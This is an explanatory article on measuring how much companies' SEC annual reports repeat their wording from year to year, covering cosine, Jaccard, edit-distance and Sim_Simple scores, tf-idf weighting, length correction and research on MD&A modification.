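# Year-over-year text similarity as a measure of stickiness in corporate filings

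## Why annual reports repeat themselves

Year-over-year text similarity measures a document's stickiness, or how much of its wording carries over from one version to the next. Accounting and finance researchers have applied it mainly to the reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. They use a computer to compare the words in a company's report with those in the previous year's report and calculate a single similarity score. A company that reprints last year's text with new figures scores higher than one that rewrites its report. Corporate reports are usually very sticky.

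The same comparison works on the safety frameworks that AI developers publish to explain how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. Developers revise these frameworks from time to time, so anyone can score the difference between the old and new versions.

### What companies file

Most US public companies must file an annual report on Form 10-K, according to the SEC's guide *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, while foreign companies usually file on other forms. The requirement comes from Sections 13 and 15(d) of the Securities Exchange Act. LexisNexis's *Form 10-K Drafting and Review* describes the 10-K as the most detailed periodic report that the SEC receives. Companies also file a shorter report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of their financial year. Anyone can download both reports from EDGAR, the SEC's online database.

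SEC rules fix the order of topics in a 10-K: the business, its risks, its properties and lawsuits, then the financial results, the directors and their pay, and the exhibits. This lets researchers compare one year's report with the next, item by item. Most research has focused on two of these items, which are mainly prose.

Item 1A, Risk Factors, lists the most significant risks to the company or its securities, generally in order of importance. The SEC made it mandatory in 2005. Companies usually describe the risks without saying how they plan to address them. Some risks apply to the whole economy, others to one industry or region, or to a single company.

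Item 7 is Management's Discussion and Analysis, or MD&A. In it, managers explain in their own words what changed from the earlier period and why, how much cash the company has and needs, which trends could alter the results, and which accounting judgments the figures depend on. It is meant to let investors see the business as its managers do and judge how well past performance predicts future performance. The text often changes little from year to year, although a reader would expect it to change with the business.

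### How a report gets written

Few companies write a 10-K from scratch. They work from a template that, according to Mondaq (2016), a site that carries law-firm advice, has typically evolved over years with heavy input from the company's accountants and lawyers. Each year the finance staff update the numbers, someone revises outdated passages, and a lawyer runs a "form check" to confirm that no required item is missing. In some years the form check finds little to add. The SEC had introduced no new disclosure requirements for reports on fiscal year 2025, so the work would consist of updating existing disclosures, according to DLA Piper's client guidance, *Updating Form 10-K for fiscal year 2025 and other annual reporting* (2026).

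Some of the repetition is accurate because the business has not changed. A water company that serves the same towns through the same pipes has no reason to describe them differently each year. But companies also have reason to reuse text when the business has changed, because new text takes more work. 10-Ks filed between 1995 and 2014 averaged 44,430 words, according to the working-paper version of *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018), and the largest companies have 60 days from the end of the financial year to file. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must both certify the report. Accountants, lawyers and these two officers have to approve any new sentence, but they have already approved last year's text.

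The law also encourages repetition. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements, or leave out material information needed to keep their statements from misleading. Investors who lose money can sue over such an omission, and Cohen and colleagues note that claims about bad news withheld from shareholders have dominated class actions of this kind. Drafters therefore have reason to keep a stale warning, which only wastes the reader's time, rather than risk a lawsuit by leaving out one that is needed.

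Warnings also protect a company that makes forecasts. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts a "safe harbor" against lawsuits if "meaningful" cautionary language accompanies them. Congress did not define "meaningful", so judges decide which warnings qualify. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate* (2018) examines more than five hundred judicial opinions, published between 1996 and 2015, on motions to dismiss suits over forecasts. Judges who found a company's warnings inadequate most often said that it had omitted a material risk, while those who found them adequate usually did so simply because the company had warned of the risks. One judge noted in Motorola's favour that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Another court accepted a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical to language approved by the Ninth Circuit",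 a federal appeals court. That ruling gives lawyers a reason to keep approved wording unchanged.

The researchers then tested the pattern statistically in 144 lawsuits in which the judge ruled on the warnings. Longer and less specific warnings were less likely to fail, although Congress and the SEC had both asked for brief warnings tailored to the company. The SEC's reviewers also seem to reward familiar wording. They look at every public company's financial statements at least once every three years and send a comment letter when they see a deficiency. Across 33,725 annual observations, companies whose risk factors used phrases common in their industry were less likely to receive a letter about those risk factors. The researchers also read 200 randomly chosen letters on risk factors. The SEC asked the company to add a risk in 57 of them and to remove one in 7.

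These tests measured whether companies use the same phrases as their competitors, not whether a company repeats itself. The reasoning still carries over fairly well, since a company's own paragraph that has survived earlier reviews and lawsuits has the same kind of track record as a competitor's. Copying competitors and repeating oneself also reinforce each other. A director at a large accounting firm told the researchers that his firm keeps a database of risk factors from past filings, and of the SEC's comments on them, which it uses to help clients draft. Allen Matkins' *Boilerplate Risk Factors* reports that four law professors who studied the Covid-19 warnings of about 3,000 companies between 2020 and 2023 also found that firms widely copied earlier disclosures.

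When the SEC considered letting companies omit part of a year-to-year comparison if it was immaterial, a committee of the accountants' body IMA replied that this would not reduce repetition. The committee argued that, because litigation is always possible, a company would find it easier to repeat the earlier disclosure than to document why leaving it out did no harm (Strategic Finance, *Exemption from Earliest-Year MD&A Reporting*). JD Supra's *Disclosure Effectiveness* reports that Keith Higgins, then the head of the SEC division that reviews filings, complained in 2014 that many companies had come to treat risk factors as "an insurance policy".

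Keeping old warnings as insurance against lawsuits may be less worthwhile than its popularity suggests. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence point out in *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that needless disclosure can also invite lawsuits, because it gives plaintiffs more statements to hold the firm to. Some lawyers also advise against simply repeating old text. JD Supra's *How to Prepare for Annual Reporting* lists risk factors among the things that companies often leave unchanged by mistake. Old warnings still tend to remain, even after the risk of litigation has fallen.

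### The SEC's complaint

In December 2001, SEC staff announced a review of the annual reports that the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, would file in 2002. The staff sent comment letters to more than 350 of the companies, and many of the comments concerned Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A). The Commission responded with a general release, 33-8350, *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition*, which took effect on 29 December 2003.

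The Commission conceded that large and complicated businesses need long explanations, but it thought too many companies had produced an MD&A that was "unnecessarily lengthy, difficult to understand and confusing". Some had restated the financial statements in prose, while others had treated the SEC's requirements as a series of technical questions to answer. Neither approach gave investors the managers' own view, which only managers can supply.

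So the SEC asked companies to take "a fresh look" at the whole section, and asked senior managers to involve themselves early in deciding what it should cover. Several of its requests bear directly on repetition from year to year:

- Companies should go back over the issues they discussed in earlier periods, and cut or drop those that no longer matter. Where an old issue does still matter, they should revise the passage so that its relevance is plain.
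- They should delete information that has gone stale or that a change in the business has made useless.
- Many would do well to open with an executive's overview of the main opportunities and risks. Since these rarely stand still, the SEC expected the overview to change over time.
- They should avoid boilerplate, meaning standard wording that could appear in any company's report. It was not enough, for example, to state that the company had adequate resources for its short-term needs if there was something more detailed and material to tell.

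The SEC also wanted managers to analyze their results. If revenue fell because the company sold fewer products, managers should explain why, for example because of manufacturing problems, a decline in quality or a stronger competitor, if the reasons were material and they could determine them. Such an explanation is hard to reuse the next year because the causes differ.

Law firms understood the message. In *SEC Issues MD&A Interpretive Guidance*, Fine, Goldstein and colleagues (2004) told clients to "start with a clean slate". Perkins Coie put the request for managers' involvement in its title, *SEC Urges Management to Pick Up the Drafting Pen* (2004). Yet the SEC stated in the release that it was creating no new legal requirements, and it phrased most of its requests as things companies "should consider". Although the staff could still send letters and the Commission could still bring cases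 under the existing rules, drafters still considered it riskier to omit something than to repeat it.

The complaint also continued long after the release. In 2020 the SEC amended the MD&A rules themselves, partly to discourage repetition, according to Nixon Peabody's *SEC amends rules to modernize MD&A and other financial disclosures* (2020), and reaffirmed the 2003 guidance. In December 2025 its chairman, Paul Atkins, again spoke of "disclosure overload". Sandy Peters of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, recalls that the institute disputed that there was such an overload as early as 2013.

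### Two uses of one score

In 2003 the Commission also instructed its staff to report back on whether the guidance had improved disclosure. An official can judge this for a handful of companies by reading their filings, but doing so for several thousand companies over many years requires a numerical measure.

Ordinary investors face a similar difficulty. Cohen and colleagues point out that nearly every table in a financial report prints earlier years' figures beside the current ones, so readers can easily see a fall in sales. In the text, managers must discuss material changes in the results, but they do not have to mark which sentences are new. Harvard Magazine observed in an article on the research that most reports include no direct discussion of how they differ from earlier ones. To see what has changed in the text, readers have to compare it with last year's report themselves. A similarity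 score automates this comparison, and researchers have used it in two ways.

One use of year-over-year similarity is to judge whether a filing is informative. Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, start from the SEC's concern about uninformative text. They reason that an MD&A is potentially uninformative if it barely changes after the company's economic position has changed a great deal. For example, if a haulage firm loses the customer that gave it two-fifths of its revenue and then files last year's discussion with new figures, its managers have evidently not explained their year. This use also requires an independent measure of how much the firm's circumstances changed, since repeating the text is no fault when they haven't.

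The other use is to infer a company's circumstances from its text, without knowing them in advance. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in the published version of *Lazy Prices*, treat repetition as the "default": firms typically repeat what they said last time, for the reasons described above, so a change means that somebody inside the firm thought it worth the trouble. If a medical device maker prints the same risk factors for eight years, then adds three paragraphs on product recalls, an outsider may suspect that something has happened, or is about to, before any news of it appears. Cohen and colleagues found that heavily changed reports tended to precede bad news.

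Similarity scores can be used to judge a filing or to look for signals about the company. The two uses are easy to confuse because the calculation can be the same, but a high score means something different in each. Near-identical text may be a sign that managers are withholding an explanation when the filing is being judged, but it suggests an uneventful year when the reader is looking for signals about the company. Both readings can be right about different firms, and an investor cannot determine from the score alone which one applies.

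The second use also depends on the repetition that the SEC criticizes. If every company rewrote its whole MD&A each year, a changed paragraph would reveal little. Changes stand out because companies usually repeat themselves, but this habit also makes unchanged text hard to interpret. A company may leave its text alone because nothing happened, or because its drafters reused it out of habit despite a bad year. A large change after long repetition is therefore better evidence that something has happened than an unchanged report is that nothing has.

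## How the similarity of two versions is calculated

Preparing the text takes longer than applying the similarity formulas, which are short, and a mistake in preparation can look exactly like a change in the report.

### Preparing the text

The filings on EDGAR go back only to the mid-1990s. Some large companies began filing electronically in 1994, and it became compulsory in 1996, with minor exceptions (Loughran and McDonald, 2016, *Textual Analysis in Accounting and Finance*). The SEC publishes a master list of each quarter's filings and their locations, so a program can fetch them in bulk. For the working paper, Cohen and colleagues downloaded every complete 10-K and 10-Q from 1995 to 2014, along with two older variants of the annual report. They compared each 10-K with the previous year's and each 10-Q with the one for the same quarter a year earlier. Comparing consecutive quarters would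 have picked up seasonal differences, such as those between an ice-cream maker's spring and summer reports.

A complete filing contains much more than the report's prose, so Cohen and colleagues removed the exhibits, pictures, spreadsheets and formatting code, and then the tables. Tables are hard to identify because companies have also used table code to lay out ordinary text. Potomac Electric Power put every paragraph of a March 2004 filing inside table code, so a program that deleted all tables would have deleted the text too. Cohen and colleagues therefore deleted a table only if more than 15% of its characters were numerals, while Loughran and McDonald set the limit at 10%.

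Such errors matter more when a program compares reports from two years. If it loses half the paragraphs of the 2004 report and none of the 2005 report, it will record a large rewrite that never happened. The errors also aren't random. Loughran and McDonald note that irregular formatting is more common in some periods and among companies of certain sizes, so a program that handles it badly may partly measure a company's size or the year instead of its writing.

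Researchers who want only the MD&A or the risk factors must also find where each section begins and ends. In principle, the program can extract the MD&A by keeping everything from "Item 7" to "Item 8", but "Item 7" also appears in the table of contents and in cross-references. Companies sometimes write the 7 as a word or a Roman numeral, misspell the title, or label the section Item 6 by mistake. Some put the whole MD&A in an exhibit, so a program that discards exhibits loses it. Cohen and colleagues started with the most common form of heading and went through the filings many times, adding rules for the exceptions and checking that they captured each section exactly once. Companies can also move material between sections, for example from the MD&A to the notes to the accounts, which lowers the similarity of the MD&A even though the report still contains the text.

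The program then splits the text into words at spaces and punctuation marks. Researchers have to decide whether "long-term" is one word or two, and whether "4.7" is a word at all. Loughran and McDonald keep only words that appear in a dictionary. They started from a list of more than 80,000 words and added any other word that occurs at least 100 times in the filings. The only proper noun in their dictionary is "Scholes", which is included because companies often cite the Black–Scholes formula for valuing options. Under such a rule, a report would score as unchanged if the only difference was the name of a new finance director.

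The similarity also depends on whether the program strips word endings. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expected demand to increase" share all five words if it does, but only four if it treats "expect" and "expected" as different words. A program that converts everything to lower case also cannot tell the verb "may" from the month of May, which makes some reports look far more hesitant than others. Comparing a report with the one for the same period a year earlier should remove much of this error, since both are likely to mention the same months.

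Finally, researchers may drop stop words, very common words that reveal little about a document's subject. The five most frequent words in 10-Ks and 10-Qs are "the", "of", "and", "to" and "in". They appear in every report, so keeping them raises many similarity scores. Depending on the list used, dropping stop words may also remove words that matter. Cohen and colleagues kept stop words in their main tests. When they repeated the tests without them, using Loughran and McDonald's recommended stop word list and cleaned copies of the filings, the results became somewhat stronger.

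### The four measures in "Lazy Prices"

Cohen and colleagues scored every pair of reports in four ways, and they illustrate the methods with three short sentences:

- A: "We expect demand to increase."
- B: "We expect worldwide demand to increase."
- C: "We expect weakness in sales."

**Cosine similarity** compares how often each word occurs. The program lists every word that appears in either document and counts its occurrences in each, which gives two term vectors of equal length. For A and B the list is *we, expect, worldwide, demand, to, increase*. The vector for A is (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1), because A lacks "worldwide", and the vector for B is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). If xᵢ and yᵢ are the counts of word i in the two documents, then

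cosine = Σxᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² × √Σyᵢ²)

The top line multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results. For A and B, this sum is 5, one for each shared word. The bottom line is √5 × √6, or about 5.48, so the score is 5 / 5.48, or 0.91. A and C share only "we" and "expect", and each has five words, so their score is 2 / (√5 × √5), or 0.40.

Each document can be pictured as an arrow whose direction depends on the proportions of its words and whose length depends on how many there are. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Cosines range from −1 to 1, but word counts can't be negative, so the lowest possible score is 0. Loughran and McDonald point out that subtracting each document's average count first would turn the formula into the ordinary correlation coefficient, and they see little reason for business researchers to prefer the cosine.

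**Jaccard similarity** ignores how often a word occurs and considers only whether it occurs:

Jaccard = number of different words in both documents / number of different words in either

A and B have five words in common out of six, which gives 0.83. A and C have two in common out of eight, which gives 0.25. Under this measure, a word that appears once in a long report counts as much as one that appears a thousand times.

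**Minimum edit distance**, which the paper calls Sim_MinEdit, is the smallest number of operations needed to turn one document into the other. Turning A into B takes one operation, inserting "worldwide". To turn A into C, Cohen and colleagues delete "demand", "to" and "increase" and add "weakness", "in" and "sales", for a total of six operations. Unlike the first two measures, this one depends on word order.

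A count of edits is not yet a similarity, because long documents naturally need more edits than short ones. The working paper reports scores between 0 and 1 without giving the formula that produced them. sec-scrapper, a program by other developers for comparing filings, uses

similarity = 1 − edits / (m + n)

where m and n are the lengths of the two texts. It also allows one item to replace another in a single operation. Applied to whole words, that rule needs only three edits to turn A into C, and the similarity is 0.70. With the six edits counted in the working paper, the same formula gives 0.40. Two researchers could therefore both report a "minimum edit distance similarity" for the same documents and publish quite different numbers.

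**Sim_Simple** comes closest to what a person sees when a word processor marks up two drafts. Cohen and colleagues used either the "Track Changes" function in Microsoft Word or "diff", a standard Unix command, to find the additions, deletions and other changes. They counted the words involved and divided by the combined size of the two documents:

c = (words in additions + deletions + changes) / (size of old document + size of new document)

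For A and B, c is 1/11, or 0.09. For A and C it is 6/10, or 0.60, if the replaced words count as both deletions and additions. But c measures change rather than similarity, so the researchers turned it around:

Sim_Simple = (c_max − c) / c_max

Here c_max is the largest c in the whole sample. Two identical documents have a c of 0 and score 1. The most changed pair always scores 0, no matter how much text its two versions still share. If the three sentences were the entire sample and A was the old version in both cases, c_max would be 0.60, so A and B would score 0.85, and A and C would score 0 despite having two words in common.

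A Sim_Simple score therefore has no meaning for one pair of documents alone. Suppose a company's c is 0.2. It scores 0.75 in a sample where the largest change is 0.8 and 0.5 in a sample where the largest is 0.4. Adding a single drastically rewritten report could raise the other companies' scores. Their order would stay the same, however, which is enough for a researcher who only wants to know which reports changed most. The working paper describes dividing by the documents' average size, while its formula divides by the sum. This discrepancy doesn't affect the scores, because it changes every c, including c_max, by the same factor of two, which the rescaling cancels out.

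Here is how the sentences compare on each measure before any rescaling:

| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Edits (insertions and deletions) | 1 | 6 |
| Share of words changed (c) | 0.09 | 0.60 |

### Giving rare words more weight

Plain counts treat every occurrence of a word alike. Yet the appearance of "indictment" in an annual report is probably bigger news than one more "the". Researchers can reflect this by multiplying each word's count by a weight that rises with the word's rarity. The usual scheme is tf-idf, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency":

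weight of a word = its count in the document × log(N / df)

N is the number of documents in a collection, and df is the number of them that contain the word. A word that appears in every document gets log(1), which is zero, so it drops out. One that appears in 50 of 1,000 documents gets log(20), or about 3 in natural logarithms. The program puts these weights into the term vectors in place of the raw counts and calculates the cosine as before.

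The result now also depends on documents other than the two being compared. In a collection of 1,000 reports, for example, all might contain "we", "expect" and "to", while 500 contain "demand", 800 contain "increase" and 200 contain "worldwide". "Worldwide" then gets the most weight because it is the rarest of these words, and since only B contains it, the cosine of A and B falls from 0.91 to 0.41. If the reports came mostly from multinationals and 900 of them contained "worldwide", with the other figures unchanged, the cosine would be 0.99.

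The formula is useless if the collection contains only the two versions being compared. Every word they share then appears in every document in the collection, so its weight is zero. Only words found in one version but not the other keep any weight, and those cannot match, so the score is 0 even if the versions differ by a single word. Anyone who uses tf-idf has to choose a wider collection, and should say which one.

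Many variants exist. In earlier work Loughran and McDonald used one that also dampens the counts:

weight = (1 + log(count)) / (1 + log(average count of the words in that document)) × log(N / df)

With this version, a word that occurs 100 times gets about 5.6 times the weight of an equally rare word that occurs once, instead of 100 times. Loughran and McDonald found that it explained their data better than simple proportions did, but they also warn that so many weighting schemes are available that a researcher can try several and keep whichever gives the best results. Brown and Tucker also used tf-idf weights, whereas the cosine in "Lazy Prices" uses plain word counts.

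### Changes that the cosine misses

Two documents have a cosine of 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions, even if they are not identical. "Revenue rose and costs fell" and "Costs rose and revenue fell" have opposite meanings, but they contain the same five words, so their cosine and Jaccard similarity are both 1. Edit distance does distinguish them, because changing one into the other takes two word deletions and two insertions.

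If a company moves a warning from tenth place to first in its risk factors, investors may infer that the risk has become more pressing, but the cosine would not change. Edit distance can overstate the same move by counting a 300-word warning as 300 deleted words and 300 new ones, as if the company had replaced it with a different warning.

Splitting a text into single words also breaks up phrases. In accounting, "substantial doubt" about a company's "ability to continue as a going concern" means it may not survive the coming year. The words "going" and "concern" don't carry that warning when they are counted separately. Some researchers count whole phrases instead, or use language models to compare meanings, but none of the four measures here does either.

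Repeating the whole text also leaves the cosine at 1. If a company pasted its MD&A into the report twice, every word count would double, and so would the top and bottom lines of the formula. The same holds for any text that grows while its words keep the same proportions. This helps researchers compare documents of different lengths, but the cosine cannot show that a report has doubled in length. Jaccard similarity would stay at 1 too. For Sim_Simple, if the MD&A has n words, the second copy adds n words to documents with a combined size of 3n, so c is one third.

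Small changes to important words are harder still. Suppose a company changes "we will repay the loan in June" to "we may repay the loan in June", and that the old report used "will" and "may" equally often, a times each. In the new report "will" occurs a − 1 times and "may" occurs a + 1 times, while every other count stays the same. Let S be the sum of the squared word counts in the old report. The top line of the cosine formula is

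S − 2a² + a(a − 1) + a(a + 1) = S

and the sum of squares for the new report is

S − 2a² + (a − 1)² + (a + 1)² = S + 2

The cosine is therefore S / √(S(S + 2)), which is very close to 1 − 1/S when S is large. If S is 40,000, the score is 0.999975. The score is even closer to 1 if the two words are not equally frequent.

An S of 40,000 is low for an annual report, since a single word that occurs 200 times contributes that much. If one in twenty of the average 10-K's roughly 44,000 words were "the", that word alone would contribute nearly five million to S, and the score after the swap would be about 0.9999998, even though the swap turns a promise to repay a loan into an option. Inserting a "not" usually lowers the score by only about half as much as the swap.

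Dropping stop words can hide the change. If both "will" and "may" are on the stop list, the program deletes them before counting, and the score is exactly 1. Stop lists differ, so a researcher who cares about such words has to check the one in use. These words can matter because, according to Loughran and McDonald, a manager might unintentionally use words such as "may", "could" and "might" more often when the company is in trouble. Tf-idf weighting also hides the change if every document in the collection contains both words, because both then get a weight of zero.

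The other measures also show little or no change when "will" is replaced by "may". If both words occur somewhere in both versions, the set of words is the same and the Jaccard similarity is exactly 1. Edit distance and Sim_Simple count the swap as only one replaced word among tens of thousands. All four measures compare words without accounting for their consequences, so correcting a street address could lower a score more than removing a promise.

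### How the scores spread in practice

Cohen and colleagues calculated each measure for 327,130 pairs of reports, both annual and quarterly. The scores spread out very differently:

| Measure | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | 1st percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.995 |
| Jaccard | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Minimum edit distance | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
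| Sim_Simple | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.43 |

The paper's text rounds the standard deviation of the cosine to 0.20. Half of all pairs have a cosine above 0.95, but a small number of heavily changed reports pull the average down to 0.87. Most companies therefore have scores close together near the top of the scale, where a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 can separate an ordinary year from one with unusually few changes.

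Similarity scores can only be interpreted if the reader knows which measure produced them. A score of 0.77 would put a report among the most repetitive 1% on Jaccard similarity but well below average on cosine similarity. Cosine similarity tends to be high largely because the most common words, such as "the" and "of", have by far the highest counts, and companies use them at much the same rate every year. Jaccard similarity gives no extra weight to frequent words. It also falls whenever a name, a rare word or, if the program keeps numbers, a figure appears in only one of the two reports.

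The average Sim_Simple of 0.15 looks oddly low for filings that mostly repeat the previous year's text. Taken literally, it means that the average pair changed 85% as much as the most heavily changed pair in the sample. This may be partly because the "diff" command normally compares texts line by line. Adding one word can make it mark the whole line as changed, and if the line breaks shift, it can mark every later line in the paragraph too. The low average is therefore weak evidence that companies rewrite most of their reports.

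The measures also differ in which reports they rank as most changed. Jaccard similarity and minimum edit distance are the most closely correlated, at 0.79. The cosine has a correlation of 0.60 with Jaccard similarity and 0.50 with edit distance. Its correlation with Sim_Simple is only 0.19 in the paper's text, or 0.21 in its table. Squaring either figure shows that one score accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in the other. A company could easily rank among the most changed on Sim_Simple but look ordinary on the cosine, for instance if it rearranged its report without altering the vocabulary. Cohen and colleagues ran their main tests separately with each of the four measures, so their findings do not depend on a single definition of change.

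## The modification score for management's discussion

Brown and Tucker introduced cosine similarity to accounting research to investigate the SEC's complaint that MD&As were uninformative. Their modification score measures how much each MD&A differs from the previous year's. They compared the score with changes at the firm, share prices and analysts' forecasts.

The study covers 10-K reports from 1997 to 2006, which include the technology boom, the crash that followed and the first three years after the SEC's guidance of December 2003. The *Journal of Accounting Research* published the paper in 2011, immediately followed by Roulstone's (2011) *Discussion of Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*.

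The calculation starts from the cosine similarity of the two MD&As and turns it round so that a higher number means more change:

raw score = 1 − cosine similarity

The raw score ranges from 0, for an MD&A that repeats last year's word for word, to 1, for one that shares no words with last year's.

### Why long documents look alike

Raw scores are hard to compare between companies because long documents tend to have higher cosines than short ones. Loughran and McDonald describe the cosine as invariant to document length, but this holds only if the words keep the same proportions as the text grows. In real documents the proportions change, and in a short text they depend heavily on chance.

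Suppose a drafter writes two documents of n words each by drawing every word at random from the same pool, so the documents have the same subject and style and differ only by chance. Let P be the probability that two words drawn from the pool are the same.

The top line of the cosine formula counts matches between the documents. There are n × n ways to pair a word from one with a word from the other, and each pair matches with probability P, so the expected total is n²P. The bottom line counts matches within each document. Here each of the n words certainly matches itself, and the other n(n − 1) pairs match with probability P. The cosine is therefore roughly

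n²P / (n + n(n − 1)P) = nP / (1 + (n − 1)P)

The words that match themselves raise the bottom line but not the top, which pulls the cosine below 1. They matter a great deal in a short document and hardly at all in a long one. If "the" makes up one word in twenty, it contributes 0.05², or 0.0025, to P, and other common words might bring the total to about 0.01. The tf-idf weights that Brown and Tucker used reduce the influence of common words, which lowers the effective value of P, perhaps to 0.001. The formula then gives these cosines for two documents that differ only by chance:

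| Words in each document | P = 0.01 | P = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

With the lower P, the raw score is 0.50 for a pair of 1,000-word documents and 0.09 for a pair of 10,000-word documents, although neither pair differs in substance. Actual cosines are higher because companies copy much of their MD&A instead of drawing words at random, but the same effect still applies to the passages they rewrite.

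The same piece of news also raises the score less in a longer MD&A. Suppose a factory burns down and the company adds 200 words about the fire to an otherwise unchanged MD&A. For simplicity, assume the passage consists of 100 words that appear nowhere else in the report, each used twice. It adds 100 × 2², or 400, to the sum of squared counts. With plain counts and a P of 0.01, that sum was about 40,000 for an MD&A of 2,000 words and 4,000,000 for one of 20,000 words. The raw score is roughly half the ratio of the added squares to the old ones, or 0.005 for the short MD&A and 0.00005 for the long one. Because the formula squares the word counts, making the MD&A ten times longer reduces the passage's effect on the score by a factor of a hundred.

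*A comparative analysis of Temporal Long Text Similarity*, which uses text similarity to predict banks' figures, cites research in which a modification score based on tf-idf vectors varied with document length.

### Correcting for length

The remedy is to compare each MD&A with others of about the same length. A regression can do this by fitting a curve through all the pairs of reports in the sample, with document length on one axis and the raw score on the other. The height of the curve at a given length is the score that a researcher would expect from length alone:

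expected score = a + b₁L + b₂L² + …

modification score = raw score − expected score

L is the length of the document. The regression fits a, b₁, b₂ and any further coefficients by minimizing the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the actual scores. Each report's remaining gap, called the residual, is its corrected score.

Here is an invented example, with L in thousands of words and only two powers of length:

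expected score = 0.30 − 0.02L + 0.0004L²

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Length of MD&A | 5,000 words | 15,000 words |
| Raw score | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Expected score | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Modification score | −0.02 | 0.04 |

Company X has the higher raw score, but it revised its MD&A slightly less than is normal for a short document. Company Y revised its text much more than other companies with long MD&As, so correcting for length ranks Company Y higher.

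The formula needs powers of L because the effect of length weakens as documents grow. The expected score in the example falls from 0.21 at 5,000 words to 0.14 at 10,000 words. A straight line through those two points would reach zero at 20,000 words and then turn negative, which is impossible for a raw score. The curve gives 0.06 at 20,000 words. But curves like this can also be wrong at extreme lengths. At 40,000 words, this one rises back to 0.14, the same expected score as for an MD&A a quarter as long. Adding higher powers lets the curve fit the data more closely, but it can still give implausible values at lengths where there are few reports.

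Corrected scores can be negative and average zero across the reports used to fit the curve, so a score measures only whether a company changed its text more or less than others did. If every company in the sample had copied four-fifths of its MD&A, about half would still have positive scores.

For the same reason, researchers who want to follow modification over time need to fit one curve to all the years together. Fitting a new curve each year would make the average score zero every year and hide any general decline.

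The correction may also remove too much. If companies with long MD&As rely more on stale text, perhaps because their lawyers are more cautious, the regression cannot distinguish this habit from the arithmetic effect of length, so it lowers the expected score for all long documents. A company that copies heavily then looks normal because others with equally long MD&As copy heavily too.

### Change in the text and change at the firm

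Even after the correction, a low score doesn't mean that an MD&A is bad, because the firm may have had a quiet year. Comparing the score with the economic change at the firm gives four combinations:

| | Little changed at the firm | Much changed at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Text barely changed** | The repetition is probably accurate | The MD&A is potentially uninformative |
| **Text changed a lot** | The company may have reworded or reorganized it | Managers have probably explained the change |

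Raw similarity does not distinguish between the two cases in the top row. Separating them requires a measure of economic change taken from outside the MD&A, for example from the accounts, because otherwise the researcher would be checking the text against itself.

Brown and Tucker found that firms with larger economic changes modified their MD&As more. In a summary, Brown calls these operational changes and notes that the SEC intended this response. The result supports the score as a measure, since random rewording would not follow events at the firm. It also counts against the harshest version of the SEC's complaint, that managers paste in last year's discussion regardless of what has happened.

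But this result is about averages, so a sizeable minority of firms could have gone through upheaval and left their text alone. It also doesn't show that the new text was any good, because a company could respond to a terrible year with several pages of new but evasive prose and receive a high score.

Text can also change for reasons unrelated to the business. Czerney and Sivadasan (2021), in *The Relative Influences of Changes in Officers and Auditors on Annual Report*, compared how the text changes when a company replaces its officers or its auditor. At smaller firms, a new chief financial officer (CFO) or external auditor appeared to have the greatest influence on the MD&A. A new CFO may simply prefer a different writing style, which would produce a high score without any economic change. But companies in trouble may be more likely to replace their CFO, so it can be hard to separate the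 effect of a new writing style from that of a change in the business.

Outside pressure can make companies change their text less. From 2005 to 2007, an SEC trial under Regulation SHO removed restrictions on short selling for a randomly selected group of companies. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. *Short-selling pressure and year-over-year MD&A modifications* compares these pilot companies with the rest during the trial. The pilot companies modified their MD&As less, and the effect was pronounced among firms with moderately good news.

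This is unusually strong evidence because the SEC chose the companies at random. On average, their businesses should have changed about as much as everyone else's, so the difference in their text must have come from the threat of short selling. Two firms can therefore go through the same economic changes and have different modification scores because their managers face different pressures. A low score after a large economic change shows that the text didn't keep up with events, but we can't tell from the score whether the drafters were lazy or the managers had a reason to keep quiet.

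A researcher could adjust the score for economic change. Suppose that firms that lose a third of their revenue have an average modification score of 0.05, and that one of them scores −0.02. Its score is 0.07 below the average for firms with a similar shock, and that difference is more informative than either score alone. Brown, Ma and Tucker (2023), in *Financial Statement Similarity*, later applied similar reasoning to the figures in the accounts. They split each firm's similarity to its industry peers into the part that its business model, economic performance and accounting policies would predict, and a residual. They then examined whether firms were more likely to attract the SEC's attention when their financial statements differed from those of their peers or from their own earlier ones.

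### What investors and analysts did

Companies usually announce their earnings before they file their 10-K. If the share price moves when the 10-K is filed, investors may therefore be responding to something other than the headline profit, and the MD&A is an obvious candidate.

Brown and Tucker related the modification score to the size of the price response, regardless of its direction, because the score doesn't measure whether the news is good or bad. If one heavily revised report raises a share price by 4% and another lowers a share price by 4%, the average return is zero, but the average magnitude of the response is 4%.

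Price responses were larger for firms with higher modification scores, but the score had no association with how much analysts revised their earnings forecasts. Brown and Tucker took this to suggest that investors use the information in the MD&A and analysts don't.

The evidence on investors is suggestive but indirect. Companies that have been through a large change tend to have volatile share prices throughout the year, including the week they file. They may also revise their risk factors and the notes to the accounts at the same time as the MD&A, so investors could be reacting to those instead. To attribute the response to the MD&A, a researcher has to allow for both possibilities, for instance by comparing the filing period with ordinary weeks for the same firm.

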